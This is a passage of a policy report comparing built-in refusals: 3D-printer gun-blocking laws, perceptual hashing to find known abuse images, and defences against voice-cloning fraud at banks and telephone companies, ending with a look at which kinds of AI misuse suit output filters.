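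In May 2026, New York passed the first law aimed at making 3D printers refuse to print guns. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports that under the law, a printer would compare every design with a library of gun parts and reject similar ones. The requirement would begin in 2029 at the earliest. An expert group must first recommend standards, and the state doesn't have to issue rules if the group finds the technology infeasible, according to *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* (Public.Law). The state may also keep a library of gun blueprints and share it with manufacturers. If the library leaked, people could misuse it, as they could a leaked list of voiceprints.

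California's governor signed a similar but weaker law on 26 September. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the law's requirements depend on whether ASTM International, which writes industrial standards, publishes a standard that shows blocking is feasible. If it does, the state has two years to write its own rules, and a ban on selling printers without blocking begins a year after that. If ASTM published just before the deadline of July 2029, the ban might not start until mid-2032. If it publishes nothing by then, the state can stop checking. Legislators removed from earlier versions a $25,000 penalty and details of what the algorithm had to do, according to Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*. Existing printers are exempt (Udinmwen, 2026, *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). In Washington state, a bill to require blocking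 stalled in March.

The main technical objection to blocking gun parts on 3D printers is that they look like other mechanical parts. Weinberg (2026), who used to oversee trust and safety at a large 3D printing service, points out that a switch for a gun's safety looks much like a switch for a door. A designer can also change a part's shape without affecting how it works, so software that looks only for known files would miss the altered part. A looser comparison would find more altered parts, but would also block more toys, film props and pipes. Physna, a company that sells shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology is ready for this use. But staff of the California Senate Committee on Public Safety could not find any performance standards for it (*AB 2047*, 2026).

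Most printers also have too little computing power to check designs themselves. They receive a long list of movements, not a picture of the finished object. In an example from the digital rights group EFF, the list for one simple rectangular part ran to 173,490 lines. The printer would have to either send each design to a company's computers for checking, which would expose private work, or accept files only from approved software.

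Weinberg contrasts 3D printers with paper printers, which are made by a few companies that discourage customers from altering them. Many 3D printers run open-source software, and hobbyists can build the machines themselves, so one software update could remove the check for everybody who installed it. *3D Printer Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) compares the plan to copy protection for music and films, which also tries to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things.

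No such requirement is in force, so there is no evidence of its effect, which may be hard to measure even later. Police in California recovered three guns without serial numbers in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, but the number then fell by 23% in two years without any printer blocking. Those figures include guns assembled from kits. If the decline continues after 2030, researchers will have trouble separating the effect of blocking from other causes, as they have with banknotes.

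### Finding copies of known abuse images

Websites have had more success finding copies of child abuse images that investigators have already identified. Microsoft developed the best-known system, PhotoDNA, in 2009 with Hany Farid, who later worked on the Barrington experiment with cloned voices. These systems reduce a picture to a short code, called a perceptual hash, that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture.

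PDQ, a system that Facebook published in 2019, works like this:

1. The software shrinks the picture and removes the colour.
2. It describes the pattern of light and dark as a combination of waves, and keeps 256 values.
3. It turns each value into a one if it is above the median and a zero if it is below.
4. It compares this code with the code of every known image and counts the positions where they differ.

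Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of the 256 positions, as two series of coin tosses would. A common cutoff for a match is 31 differences. The wide gap between copies and unrelated pictures lets a website check uploads against millions of known images with few false matches. With voices, the similarity scores of two people can easily overlap with those of one person on different days.

The method works by looking for copies of pictures already on the list. A new photograph of the same child has a different code, and so does a new AI-generated image. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024, and each was new to the list when it first appeared.

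Companies use classifiers, which estimate what a picture shows, to find new material. These can make a different kind of mistake by flagging innocent pictures. In 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google had flagged photographs a father took of his young son to show a doctor. Police cleared the father, but Google did not restore his account.

How well matching works also depends on where the check runs. Users can't remove a check that runs on a website's own computers, but it misses pictures sent in encrypted messages. Apple announced in 2021 that it would match pictures on customers' phones before they reached its online storage. Researchers soon extracted the matching software and created unrelated pictures with identical codes. Apple dropped the plan in 2022, after strong objections from privacy groups.

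The US clearing house for reports of child abuse material received 20.5 million reports in 2024, many of them from automatic matching. Companies therefore find a lot of material and can pass it to police, but the number of reports doesn't measure how much abuse or sharing the system prevents, because offenders may move to private channels.

### What makes a built-in refusal work?

The table scores each case on six conditions. The voice column describes cloning in general, including models that people run privately.

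| Condition | Banknotes | DNA orders | 3D-printed guns | Known abuse images | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target is fixed and recognisable | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| There are few suppliers | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Users cannot remove the check | Partly | Mostly | No | Mostly | No |
| False blocks are cheap | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No, but they are rare | No |
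| Partial success is worth having | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Another layer catches what gets through | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

For a built-in refusal, having a fixed target matters most, because it also makes false blocks less common. Software that detects known abuse images does well even though a false match has serious consequences, because it makes so few false matches. Voice filters have a changing target, and some customers may badly need voice cloning, including people who are losing their speech.

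Stopping half the attempts to counterfeit banknotes or clone protected voices prevents roughly half the harm, if the people stopped don't try another tool. But a single successful biological attack could kill very many people, so a DNA screen that stops nine attackers out of ten might still leave an unacceptable risk. Screening is worth having, but nobody should rely on it alone. Gronvall calls it one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

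Banknote detection does well on nearly every condition that makes a refusal practical to build, but the evidence that it reduced counterfeiting is still weak. A refusal's effect also depends on how many people have no other way to do the same thing. Home counterfeiters, for instance, could use an older program without the detection.

### Checking a voice when it arrives

A shop can test a banknote when someone offers it, whichever machine printed it, but a person who answers a phone call has no good way to tell from the sound whether a voice is cloned. They can still check the caller's identity in other ways.

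The simplest improvement is for banks to stop treating a voice as proof of identity. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI clone of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank, and in late 2024 a BBC reporter passed voice checks at Santander and Halifax in the same way. Some financial institutions were still accepting voiceprints in July 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that this terrified him. If a bank verifies identity with a separate device or app instead, a cloned voice can't pass the check, even if the clone is perfect and came from an open model.

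Call-back rules work on the same principle. Anyone who receives an urgent request for money hangs up and rings the supposed caller on a number they already have. Asking a question that only the real person could answer can also work. In 2024 a Ferrari executive became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the company's chief executive, and the caller hung up when asked which book he had recently recommended.

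Two cases from 2025 show how much an impersonation's success depends on whether the recipient checks that it is real. Someone used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers and two American politicians, and a US official said the attempts had failed. In Italy, fraudsters imitated the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked wealthy business people for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Police later traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it, so a slower safeguard worked after the call had deceived him.

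These are individual stories, and failed scams rarely become public. Nobody appears to have reliably measured how often families or companies follow a call-back rule under pressure. A frightened grandparent may forget it, and the caller will usually insist on secrecy or say the phone is broken.

Telephone companies can check where a call comes from. In the United States, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a digital signature that includes a grade for how sure it is that the caller may use the displayed number. This makes it harder to fake a relative's number, but the system doesn't examine the voice. It also depends on the company to check callers carefully. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls the highest grade, although they displayed someone else's number, and paid a $1 million penalty in 2024. Older parts of the network can't carry the signatures,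 and in April 2025 the US communications regulator was still proposing rules to fill that gap.

Platforms can look for clones after someone has posted them, as YouTube now does for its creators' voices, but such searches don't cover phone calls. YouTube doesn't appear to have published how many clones it finds or misses.

The checks at banks and telephone companies meet several of the conditions that voice generators don't. There are far fewer banks than people with a copy of Qwen3-TTS, regulators already supervise banks, and a fraudster can't delete a bank's security check. A bank that asks for a different proof also doesn't need to decide whether a voice is real. These checks protect money better than reputation, because people don't call a politician to verify a scandalous recording before sharing it.

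### Which kinds of AI misuse resemble banknotes?

Built-in refusals suit misuse where the output has to match something specific and few people have a lawful reason to produce it. Copies of known abuse images fit this description best. A chatbot repeating a whole copyrighted song also fits fairly well, because software can compare the output with the original lyrics. Requests for pictures of a famous person by name are easy to recognise, but some are for lawful satire.

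Most misuse of AI is harder to recognize. A fraudulent email may contain the same sentences as an honest one, and a program that tests a company's security may be identical to one that attacks it. Propaganda can make the same point in endless different words. Software can't reliably determine a request's purpose from the request alone, and an exact list of forbidden outputs would miss almost all misuse of these kinds.

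Dangerous biology is an intermediate case. A model can express the same advice in many ways, but anyone acting on it needs materials, and a DNA supplier can check an order wherever the design came from. It may therefore be easier to refuse at a later step, where there are fewer suppliers, than in the AI model. For voice fraud, that step is usually the payment.

### False assurance or useful friction?

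Critics think weak refusals give people a false sense of safety. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing told Lieb that his group supports the gun-blocking legislation, but said "it's not going to work" and called it mostly a political statement. Weinberg objects that a measure can intrude on everybody and still fail to stop a modestly motivated person. A government that has announced a block may also feel less pressure to pay for something better.

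Supporters reply that a refusal doesn't have to stop determined people to be useful. All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic*, which criticizes the gun laws, accepts that banknote detection was never aimed at criminals. Many people act on impulse or have little skill, and some will give up if the first tool refuses. Gun control groups make a similar case about teenagers and others who can't legally buy a gun.

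Both sides could be right about different parts of the same system. If a block prevents a share p of impersonations, and recipients catch a share c of the rest, then

share of attempts that succeed = (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Suppose that without a block, recipients catch half of all attempts and the other half succeed. A block that prevents 18% of attempts, as in the earlier example of a good filter with lax competitors, would reduce the share that succeed to 41%. But if people then trusted voices more and caught only 35% of the remaining attempts, 53% of all attempts would succeed, more than with no block. The block would reduce successful attempts only if recipients caught more than about 39% of the remaining ones.

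These numbers are invented, and no study seems to have measured whether blocks on cloning make people less careful. The effect is probably small now, because few people who answer a suspicious call know that ElevenLabs keeps a list of no-go voices. It could grow if a government advertised a compulsory list as protection against voice fraud, or if a bank cited such a list to justify still accepting voiceprints. A company can avoid most of the danger by describing its block as an obstacle for casual users and telling customers that a familiar voice no longer proves who is speaking.
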